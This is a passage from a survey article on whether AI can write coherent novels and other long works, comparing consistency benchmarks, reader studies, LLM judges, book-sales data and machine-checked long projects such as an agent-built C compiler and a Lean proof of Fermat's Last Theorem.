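| GPT-5 on ConWriter's 20 prompts, at 12,000 words | 0.20 | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the same prompts | 0.66 | 3.2 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Wan and Chen's test, counting error subtypes | 6.2 | 9.4 times |
| The same stories, counting every reported contradiction | 9.3 | 1.5 times |

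The last two rows differ only in the counting rule. The code that Li, Guo and colleagues released counts how many of the 19 subtypes occur in a story, so three wrong birth dates count once. Wan and Chen report this number too, but their main figures count every contradiction.

The largest increase comes with the change of judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may find more real errors than o4-mini, which missed 45% of planted errors, and it also raises false alarms. The instructions probably matter too. In one check, Wan and Chen found that a misplaced instruction about the scoring window could cut the number of reports by almost two-thirds.

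Together, the judge and the counting rule account for a factor of about 14, the choice of model for about 3, and the prompts and length for about 2. This breakdown is rough because the comparison between GPT-5 and DeepSeek depends on about 5 contradictions against 16, and because the two studies used different prompts and different methods of direct writing. Wan and Chen asked for the whole story in one call, while the ConWriter paper reports about 20 calls per story with DeepSeek.

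The two studies apparently also ran DOME differently, since one reports about 3,500 calls per story and the other about 32. Running both judges on the same stories would separate most of these causes. Until someone does that, comparing CEDs from different studies makes no sense.

### Non-fiction books

DeepWriter, which Wang, Hu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, writes non-fiction books of more than 100,000 words. It simulates a panel of experts who argue about the outline, then searches for sources, writes each section with citations, and adds pictures and trivia. It uses Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, for all the writing.

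The researchers compared its books with 18 published ones, half in Chinese and half in English. They created a 100-point measure called BookScore, on which DeepWriter got 80.92:

| Part of the score | DeepWriter | Co-STORM, the best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 21.30 | 17.88 |
| Main text | 37.05 | 29.35 |
| Trivia | 9.19 | None |
| Images | 13.38 | None |
| Total | 80.92 | 47.23 |

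Two-thirds of DeepWriter's lead comes from trivia and images, which the earlier systems don't produce. Its lead is about 11 points on the outline and main text alone.

BookScore measures how much the generated text overlaps with the published book, whether the cited sources support it, and how an LLM judge rates qualities such as organisation and interest. The paper gives DeepWriter's citation precision as 78% in a table but 68% in the text. The lower figure would put DeepWriter slightly behind Co-STORM.

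None of the listed measures counts contradictions between chapters. If chapter 3 defined a term one way and chapter 20 another, the book could still get a high score. DeepWriter therefore shows that a system can produce an organised, well-sourced text of this length, but not that the text is consistent. Non-fiction may also be easier to keep consistent than a novel, because the system can look up a fact about Bitcoin in outside sources but can find a character's birthplace only in the novel itself.

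Statistical measures of coherence can also miss contradictions in a story. Nhek reports in *Coherence in natural and artificial texts* that long texts by a language model can resemble human books in how patterns and information extend across the whole text. A novel could match human books on these measures even if a character who died in chapter 5 reappeared alive in chapter 30 without explanation.

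## What do readers find in whole books written by AI?

Readers of whole AI-written novels report interesting ideas and descriptions, but also repetition, weak dialogue and stories that don't stay coherent over their full length. Few studies have asked people to read such books. Most of the evidence comes from single chapters, short stories, excerpts or sales figures, and each leaves out something that matters in a novel.

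A novel can reach its intended length, avoid contradicting itself, hold a reader's interest and have literary merit. These standards are easy to confuse, but a book can meet some and not others. A phone book is long and consistent but doesn't hold a reader's interest. Popular thrillers hold millions of readers despite holes in their plots, and critics may still think little of them. AI writing systems can already produce texts of 100,000 words, though with many contradictions, and that length doesn't show whether anyone would want to keep reading.

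### Forty-one AI-written novels

The most direct evidence comes from AutoFiction, a website and writing system by Chau Minh Pham, Yapei Chang and Mohit Iyyer. The site hosts 41 AI-written books in various genres, all labeled as AI-generated. It collects reviews, comments on chapters and paragraphs, and data such as reading time. *AutoFiction*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, summarizes the first responses. Readers found interesting descriptions and concepts, but the books often failed in long-range coherence and prose quality. Common faults were repeated ideas, distracting details and weak dialogue.

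The University of Maryland's *Autofiction*, the documentation for the project's code, explains how the system works. A person writes the premise, and AI agents, mostly running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, do the rest:

1. An agent writes an outline.
2. Agents draft the chapters in parallel.
3. Agents review each chapter and the whole book, and search across chapters for inconsistencies and overused phrases.
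4. The system collects these findings, and agents revise the chapters.

With two rounds of review and revision, an 18-chapter novel takes about 200 agent jobs and costs $120 to $250 at standard prices. Generating a 100,000-word story with NSTAgent cost $1.32. According to *Artifacts*, Autofiction's archive of the books, no person edited the text of the novels, although a few needed manual intervention.

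Drafting in parallel may explain some of the repetition. If 18 agents write from the same outline at once, none of them can see that another has already used a metaphor or staged the same kind of argument. The review stages are supposed to catch redundant chapters, repetitive scenes and flat dialogue, but readers complained about much the same problems. Either the reviewing agents missed a lot or the revisions didn't fix what they found. But many of the books came from earlier versions of the system that lacked some of these stages.

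Readers also knew that AI had written the books, which may have made some of them harsher. People who visit a website of AI novels may not be typical readers. The site has no human novels for comparison, so we can't tell how often readers would make the same complaints about an unknown human author.

### Good openings and weak endings

*Towards A "Novel" Benchmark* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Chinese fiction by people, by models and by both together on ten measures, which ranged from the whole work down to its details. In the human evaluation, AI fiction tended to start well and end badly. The study appeared in July 2025, so its models were older than AutoFiction's.

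This pattern makes sense because a writer can raise questions in the opening without answering them, but has to answer them in the ending using what the earlier chapters set up. Similarly, Zierstek and colleagues' book-writing model followed its own plans less closely in later chapters.

In *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, Elkins (2026) points to a particular difficulty with plot twists, which should surprise readers when they happen and seem inevitable in hindsight. For example, a novel might reveal in chapter 30 that the housekeeper is the heir's mother. Readers shouldn't guess this in chapter 10, but after the reveal they should remember that only the housekeeper knew the words of the nursery song. The song has to appear early and seem trivial at the time, which is hard for a model to arrange when it writes from beginning to end without going back to revise.

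Elkins calls this a practical obstacle, and AI writing systems have ways around it. An outline can set the twist in advance, and a revision can add the song to chapter 3 afterwards. AutoFiction's system uses both, but its books still had trouble with long-range coherence, so these tools are evidently not enough.

### How AI plots differ from human ones

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with AI versions. A model inferred a writing prompt from each human story, and five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote a story from that prompt. The stories averaged about 4,750 words. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether the narrator comments on its theme. People who checked a sample of these answers mostly agreed with them.

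| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Ending brings understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Physical sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| References to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |

Human stories also jumped around in time more often, and their surprises did more to change the meaning of earlier scenes, which is the skill Elkins describes.

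A program could tell human stories from AI ones using only the answers about narrative, not style. It scored 93.2% on macro-F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. When Russell and colleagues had a model edit the clichés and overwritten passages out of 278 AI stories, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. Fixing the sentences therefore leaves most of these differences in place.

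The AI stories also resembled each other. Of the six versions of each story, the human one was the most unusual 58% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance. A reader wouldn't notice this from a single AI story but might after reading ten.

None of these differences is a fault in itself, since many good stories have one plotline and a clear moral. The human stories came from published books, so editors had already selected them. A short prompt may also leave out a story's subplots, which would make the AI versions simpler for reasons largely unrelated to the models' tendencies.

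A lack of subplots probably does more harm in a novel than in a short story. A 5,000-word story can manage with one thread, but a 100,000-word book usually needs several. A model that stretches one thread over a whole book may repeat itself, a complaint AutoFiction's readers made. This is only a guess, because StoryScope did not include any novels.

### Why LLM judges are more generous

LLM judges often give AI fiction excellent marks. NSTAgent's 100,000-word stories averaged above 9 out of 10 for writing quality with DeepSeek. *WebNovelBench* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used an LLM judge to compare 24 models with 4,000 popular Chinese web novels. Nine models ranked above 98% of the novels, and the best, Qwen3-235B, ranked above 99.9%.

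The models from 2025 wrote passages of at most 4,096 tokens, not novels, so this result should not be read literally as showing that they wrote better than nearly every popular web novelist. They wrote each passage from a synopsis that listed the characters, plot points and important scenes of an existing chapter, so a human author had already invented the story and decided what should happen next. The coherence score covered transitions between scenes but not agreement between distant chapters.

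The prompt also gave the models the eight scoring criteria, which the novelists never saw. Two of them were the use of literary devices, such as metaphor, and the richness of sensory detail. GPT-4o ranked at the 69th percentile. It differed most from Qwen3-235B on these two criteria, by 1.25 and 1.34 points on a five-point scale, compared with only 0.41 points on the balance between characters. According to StoryScope, AI stories already contain more sensory writing than human ones, so a judge using these criteria rewards a habit that may tire a human reader by chapter 10.

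The judge has some use, since it gave high scores to 25 novels that had won the Mao Dun Prize, a major Chinese literary award. But a test that separates prize-winning human novels from ordinary ones may not work on AI text. Rich metaphors may be a sign of other skills in a human author, but a model can produce them without having those skills.

An LLM judge also rates each book by itself, so it doesn't mark a book down for repeating others. If every AI novel ends with a hero who accepts the past, each may deserve a good mark, but a person who has read several will see the ending coming. Studies give further reason to doubt LLM judges' ratings. In tests by Chen, Dong and colleagues, judges agreed with experts on creative writing little more often than chance. Wang and colleagues found only moderate correlations with human ratings, even after assigning different models to different levels of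 the evaluation.

Prejudice against AI may explain some of the disagreement, because AutoFiction's human readers knew that AI had written the books. But it is unlikely to explain complaints as specific as repeated concepts and weak dialogue, especially since the same readers praised the ideas.

### Readers sometimes prefer AI excerpts

AI can already compete with trained writers over a few hundred words. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had graduates of leading US creative-writing programmes and AI models imitate 50 award-winning authors in up to 450 words. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and examples in one condition, and fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works in the other.

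Then 28 trained writers and 516 general readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them. The table shows roughly how often they preferred the AI excerpt for writing quality. The middle column is converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers | AI with a prompt | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

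Trained writers clearly preferred human prose to prose from prompted AI, but they preferred the AI prose when the model had been fine-tuned. General readers preferred AI prose with or without fine-tuning, though they barely agreed with one another about individual excerpts. Fine-tuning also removed many of the quirks of AI prose, such as its frequent clichés. A leading detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

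The result suggests that the bland prose of AI assistants is a practical limit, because further training on a single author overcame it. But a 450-word excerpt is less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel. The writers and models also received detailed instructions about the content and imitated an existing author's style. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose excerpts partly because models of the time could not sustain quality, theme and plot over thousands of words. They did not account for the human effort needed to turn such passages into a publishable novel.

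*If you think AI can write your book* (Bransford, 2026) argues that a good book depends most on its voice, which AI can imitate but not create. Bransford, a novelist who sells editing services, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for an opening scene in Bransford's style and thought the result a poor likeness. This is weak evidence because Bransford tried only one prompt, judged the imitation personally, and did not try fine-tuning. The essay's better argument is that a novel has no filler. The passages that take a character from one big scene to the next also convey the voice and the setting, so an author can't write the important parts and leave the rest to AI. A test on excerpts cannot show whether this is true.

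People can also get better work out of models by generating many versions and choosing among them. The writer Gwern reports in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025) that this method had begun to produce good short pieces. Choosing takes much longer when the works are long. At 250 words a minute, a person can read 100 poems of 100 words each in 40 minutes, but 100 novels of 100,000 words each would take 667 hours. An LLM judge could choose instead, but only if its taste were reliable.

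### What sales show

AI-written fiction sells, but it sells fewer copies per title than human fiction. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched the novels to their Amazon sales. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Books in which the detector flagged more than a quarter of the passages made up 20% of the titles but 12.1% of copies sold around launch. On average, they sold about half as many copies as books with no detected AI text.

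Some AI-heavy books sold very well. The most successful earned $643,000 from 80,431 sales within a year of its release. AI-heavy books' share of sales grew from almost zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026.

The study cites work by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that books with AI text in their previews got lower ratings and sold less. Sales are a poor measure of whether a book holds a reader's interest, because people pay before they read. Ratings are better evidence, because they usually come from people who have at least started the book.

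It is also unclear how much of these books AI wrote. If the detector flagged 30% of a novel's passages, a person may still have written most of it. Detectors also miss some AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions about non-fiction, warns that detectors' accuracy depends heavily on how the text was produced.

The market study also roughly measured originality by counting phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five other books and nowhere in a huge sample of web text. These borrowed phrases made up 42% of the text in AI-heavy bestsellers, 37% in self-published bestsellers without AI text and 19% in novels that had won or been nominated for major literary awards. The two groups of bestsellers were much closer to each other than either was to the award-recognized novels.

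### Coral Hart's 371 books

Coral Hart, the pseudonym of a South African author, is the best-known producer of AI-assisted novels. The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026) reports that Hart has published 371 titles, many of them romances, since February 2025, or about 18 a month. Hart had worked in publishing for 14 years and written several dozen books without AI.

Hart says that simply asking ChatGPT or Claude to write a book produces "a flaming dumpster fire of trash". Instead, Hart decides on the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and the system then drafts the whole book in one sequence. By Hart's account, the first draft is usually not good. Further AI passes check for dropped plot threads, flat middles and characters whose eyes have changed colour. A human proofreader then removes remaining signs of AI and rewrites some passages.

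Hart estimates total sales at more than a million books and earnings in 2026 at more than $1 million. An earlier report, which Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues cite, put sales at roughly 50,000 copies for more than 200 novels released in a single year. The two sales figures may cover different periods, and the larger one may include books that Hart wrote without AI.

Hart tells critics that readers return bad books. That would be a good argument if Hart published the return rate or the share of readers who finish a book. The case shows that one experienced author can produce and sell AI-assisted novels in large numbers, but not how consistent the books are or how much of their quality comes from the outlines and the proofreader.

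### The dispute over Thélyson Orélien's novel

A much more literary book may also involve AI, but its author denies it. *C'était ça ou mourir*, by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, sold nearly 65,000 copies in six weeks, according to RTL's *Si le livre est bon, on s'en fout* (2026). Critics praised it before people accused Orélien of using AI. *Thélyson Orélien répond aux accusations d'usage de l'intelligence artificielle dans son roman* (2026) reported on 13 October that he had rejected the accusations in a public statement.

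Eight days later, the publisher, Boréal, said that metadata in the novel's working files showed it was partly written with AI. Fabris (2026) reports in *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* that Boréal also broke with Orélien. The novel had been shortlisted for the Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, but was withdrawn after the accusations.

Traces in a file might show that someone used an AI tool, but they don't necessarily show whether it wrote chapters, polished sentences or corrected spelling. The book's success is therefore not good evidence about what AI can write. Sales also peaked after the accusations, so some buyers may have bought the book out of curiosity about the scandal.

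### Non-fiction

In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls models "genuinely horrible" at long technical writing, though non-fiction might seem easier than fiction because a model already knows many of the facts and doesn't need to invent a plot. Lambert, who recently finished a textbook on training language models with human feedback, had expected them to have become much better at it by now. He says they can get a sentence right, but their chapters are confusingly worded and badly organised, and contain random conceptual errors.

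The same models were very useful for small, well-defined jobs. GPT-5.5 Pro found subtle typos throughout a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages, and Claude gave good editorial suggestions. Less than 1% of the book's text came from AI. Lambert estimates that models can save 10% to 20% of the effort of writing such a book, and expects people to do much of the work on the best textbooks for at least another two to five years.

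Lambert suspects that small errors build up as a model adds one passage after another, and thinks reinforcement learning has reduced this problem in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. This is one expert's experience with models that have since been replaced, and an expert will notice faults that a beginner would miss. DeepWriter's book-length non-fiction got respectable automatic scores for its outline and main text, so Lambert's complaint about organisation is another case where a knowledgeable reader may be stricter than a benchmark.

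### Thresholds that people set in advance

In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list by 2049. It is hard to say whether AI has already done this. One of Hart's novels reached Amazon's top 100, not the *Times* list, and Hart planned the book and had a person correct it. High sales would also be weak evidence of literary merit.

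The AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage set a higher standard in a bet they announced at the end of 2024. One of its ten tasks is for AI to write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, which is still a year away, so he could win even if AI fails this task. AutoFiction's novels come close to meeting the condition on human involvement, but their readers' complaints suggest they are far from Pulitzer quality.

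## Do models manage long work better when a machine can check it?

Yes, models manage far longer work when a machine can check it. In 2026, teams of AI agents wrote a working compiler of 100,000 lines and a formal proof of 13 million lines. Both are much longer than a novel, and their parts have to fit together exactly, so length alone can't explain why AI-written novels go wrong. But proofs and novels also differ in other ways, and a program can pass its tests and still be badly designed.

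### A compiler written by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run, in two weeks. Carlini let the agents choose their own tasks. Each agent started a session with no memory of earlier ones, read the project's notes, and claimed a task by creating a file so that no other agent would take it. It then did the task, merged its work into the shared code, and started again.

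The compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The project cost just under $20,000, and the agents wrote 140 million tokens. If a line of code has about ten tokens, the finished program is about a million tokens long, so the agents wrote roughly 140 tokens for each token in the final version. At that ratio, a 130,000-token novel would take 18 million tokens of drafts, notes and corrections.

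Carlini spent most of the effort on tests, because agents with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. Compiling Linux was especially difficult. It was a single test that either passed or failed, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini therefore used GCC, an established C compiler, for most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If Linux then worked, the new compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, an agent could switch more files to GCC until it had narrowed down the fault. This let each agent fix a different bug.

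This method works because two compilers can each translate part of the same program. It would not work for a novel, because replacing most of the chapters with another author's would produce a different story.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in a 129-page paper that builds on a large earlier literature. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete proof that a computer can check, which Claude wrote in Lean over 11 days in August. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems in it and about 533,000 smaller supporting results. Assuming ten tokens a line, the proof is as long as a thousand novels and more than a hundred times as long as the largest context windows of current models, so no agent could have had more than a tiny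 part of it in context at once.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that early attempts with Lean alone failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped build (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me keeps a shared map of all the statements and how they depend on each other. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and the others can see which of these still need a proof.

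In November, Anthropic repeated the project with a newer model and without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One agent led 999 others, and they coordinated through a shared database. The new team had a good deal of help from the first project, including a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they used and 47 results that the earlier agents had already proved.

| | Compiler | Fermat, August | Fermat, November |
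|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 100,000 | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Agents | 16 | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | 140 million | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Unknown | At least $80,000 at list price |
| Human help | Tests and working environment | A researcher's direction and Prove2Me | List of statements, definitions and 47 results |

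The $80,000 estimate covers only output tokens, at the model's price of $40 per million (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Why checking helps

An agent working in Lean writes a step, runs the checker, reads the error message and tries again until the step passes. In the error-and-repair model, this makes the repair rate very high. NSTAgent almost never corrected its text, because it got no feedback on where the mistakes were.

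Proofs are also easier to divide than novels. An agent that uses a theorem needs only its statement, which may take one line, and not the proof, which may take thousands. A chapter summary can leave out details that later chapters need. For example, the summary "The housekeeper sings to the child" omits the words of the song, which might expose the housekeeper in chapter 30.

It is hard to tell how much of the success comes from checking and how much from this division into parts, because none of these projects tested the same agents on the same long task with and without a checker.

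Checking also helps during training, before the work begins. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) cites an MIT Technology Review report that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics. A model that starts work on a compiler has therefore had a lot of practice at similar tasks, which it probably hasn't had at writing novels.

### What checking misses

A model may be unable to fix a fault even when a checker reports it. One agent had the job of making the compiled programs efficient, but Carlini's compiler with all its optimizations on still produces slower programs than GCC with its optimizations off. For one kind of processor, Linux needs start-up code that fits within 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took more than 60 kilobytes, so the compiler uses GCC for this step. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added stricter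 automatic tests but still concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

Other faults don't show up in tests. The agents often wrote new code for something the program could already do, so Carlini assigned one of them to merge the duplicates. Readers of AI novels complain of similar repetition. Carlini rated the code as reasonable but well below what an expert would write. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, summarizes a review by Chris Lattner, creator of the LLVM compiler system. Lattner was generally impressed, but argued that good software depends on judgment and clear abstractions, and that design matters more once AI can do the implementation.

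The Fermat proof has the same weakness. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who is running a separate project to formalize the theorem, compiled Anthropic's proof and confirmed that it is valid. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard says the proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Buzzard's project also aims to add basic definitions to Mathlib and to create a document that lets people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's proof does neither, and Anthropic says it is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

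Lean doesn't measure how clear or concise a proof is. It accepted both the August proof and the November one, which is a seventh as long. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank even more within days of its release.

The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short false proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1. The developers have since fixed the bug. Running several independently written checkers, as volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis, reduces this risk because they are unlikely to share a bug.

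### Does entropy put a lower ceiling on fiction?

Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that creative writing has a lower ceiling than proof in principle. This working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore defines the highest reliability that any model can reach on a task as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y|X) / H(Y)

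X is the prompt and Y is the target output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the target before anyone sees the prompt, H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and I(X;Y) is the difference between them. Suppose 1,024 texts are equally likely at first and the prompt narrows them to eight. The uncertainty falls from 10 bits to 3, so R* is 70%.

A model's only input is the prompt, so its output can't contain more information about the target than the prompt does. This holds for every architecture and any amount of training.

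Majumdar then divides tasks into three groups:

- **Fully verifiable:** the prompt determines the answer, as in arithmetic or formal proof, so R* is 1.
- **Ideally verifiable:** the prompt lacks some information, but a search or a better prompt could supply it. Factual questions are an example.
- **Unverifiable:** the right output depends partly on taste, which no prompt can fully specify. Creative writing belongs here, so its ceiling always stays below 1.

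R* measures how well a model can match one particular text, but a story can continue in many good ways. Suppose a mystery has 1,000 possible endings that readers would like equally. A model that always wrote one of them would please its readers every time but match the author's ending only once in a thousand attempts, so a low R* would not show that the model writes badly.

Majumdar recognizes this problem for code. Many different programs can meet the same specification, so the paper counts any program that passes the tests as correct, which brings R* back to 1. Formal proofs need the same allowance, because the two Fermat proofs are both correct but very different texts. For prose, the paper allows for paraphrases but not for an equally good but different plot. Much of the gap between proof and fiction therefore comes from applying a stricter standard to fiction.

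According to a related theorem in the paper, no fixed checker can be perfectly accurate when taste matters. The proof relies on the claim that a checker that accepts every valid output gives no useful signal, because it can't choose between them. But such a checker could still reject every bad output, as Lean does with proofs.

Part of Majumdar's argument still holds despite the objection, because readers disagree about what is good. If 60% of readers want a happy ending, 40% want a tragic one and nobody accepts both, a writer who doesn't know the reader's taste can please at most 60%. But human novelists have the same limit, and asking the reader would remove it. A novel can also be good without pleasing everyone.

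Disagreements about taste don't explain contradictions in a novel either. Whether a character was born in 1961 or 1963 depends only on the text, so a novel's consistency is in principle as checkable as a computer program. But there is no reliable tool for checking it.

### Do errors spread further in fiction than in code?

Majumdar also argues that mistakes do more damage in creative writing than in code. On this view, most words in code depend mainly on others nearby, so an error stays local, while every line in a poem can affect every other, so one early error can spoil the whole poem. Majumdar concludes that checking each step helps with code but not with creative writing, where quality depends on what comes later.

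The evidence for this is weak. The paper measured dependence between words only within the first 32 tokens of each text, which is too few to show anything about chapters. Its proof also has a gap, because it uses an assumed upper limit on the damage errors do in creative writing to establish a lower limit.

In Carlini's compiler, new features broke distant parts of the program, and some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. In fiction, ConWriter roughly halved the density of reported contradictions by checking every scene, but this doesn't show that its stories were better to read.

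### A growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR similarly found that none of the evaluations designed by models was useful. Both results show a gap, but a single measurement can't show that it is growing.

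The Remote Labor Index makes the claim harder to assess, because scores have risen fast even though people judge the work. The index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects worth more than $140,000 in total, and Scale AI, which helped create the index, says the median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

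The best agent scored 2.5% when the *Remote Labor Index* paper came out in October 2025. By July 2026 the top score was 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. On 240 projects, that is an increase from about 6 successes to about 99 in 13 months.

This shows that AI can improve even on work that a machine can't mark. It doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues, because performance can rise on both kinds of work while the gap between them grows, and there is no common scale for comparing a proof with an animation. The projects are also less open-ended than they may seem. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that such tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. A client's brief for a floor plan settles most of what a good result must contain, far more than a request for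 a novel does.

*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) argues that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. On one test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Another test compares how models and experts rate philosophical arguments, and Todd expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues.

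A larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 60,000 of experienced workers' evaluations of how well AI performed text-based job tasks. It also found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few narrow areas.

Todd's case is weaker for novels. Todd lists creative writing among the few skills that may be improving more slowly than average. Some of the evidence that it is improving comes from side-by-side ratings of models' creative writing, which don't measure whether a whole book is coherent. Other evidence comes from the growing sales of books containing AI-generated text, but these don't show how much of the work people did.

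Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on tasks that are hard to check, but more slowly. A rough calculation supports this for novels. Reading 10,000 attempts at a 100,000-word book once each, at 250 words a minute, would take about 67,000 hours and cost $1.3 million at $20 an hour. Readers often disagree, so a developer might want ten for each book, which would cost $13 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but a single verdict on a whole book would give the model far less to learn from than Lean's error messages, which show exactly which step failed.
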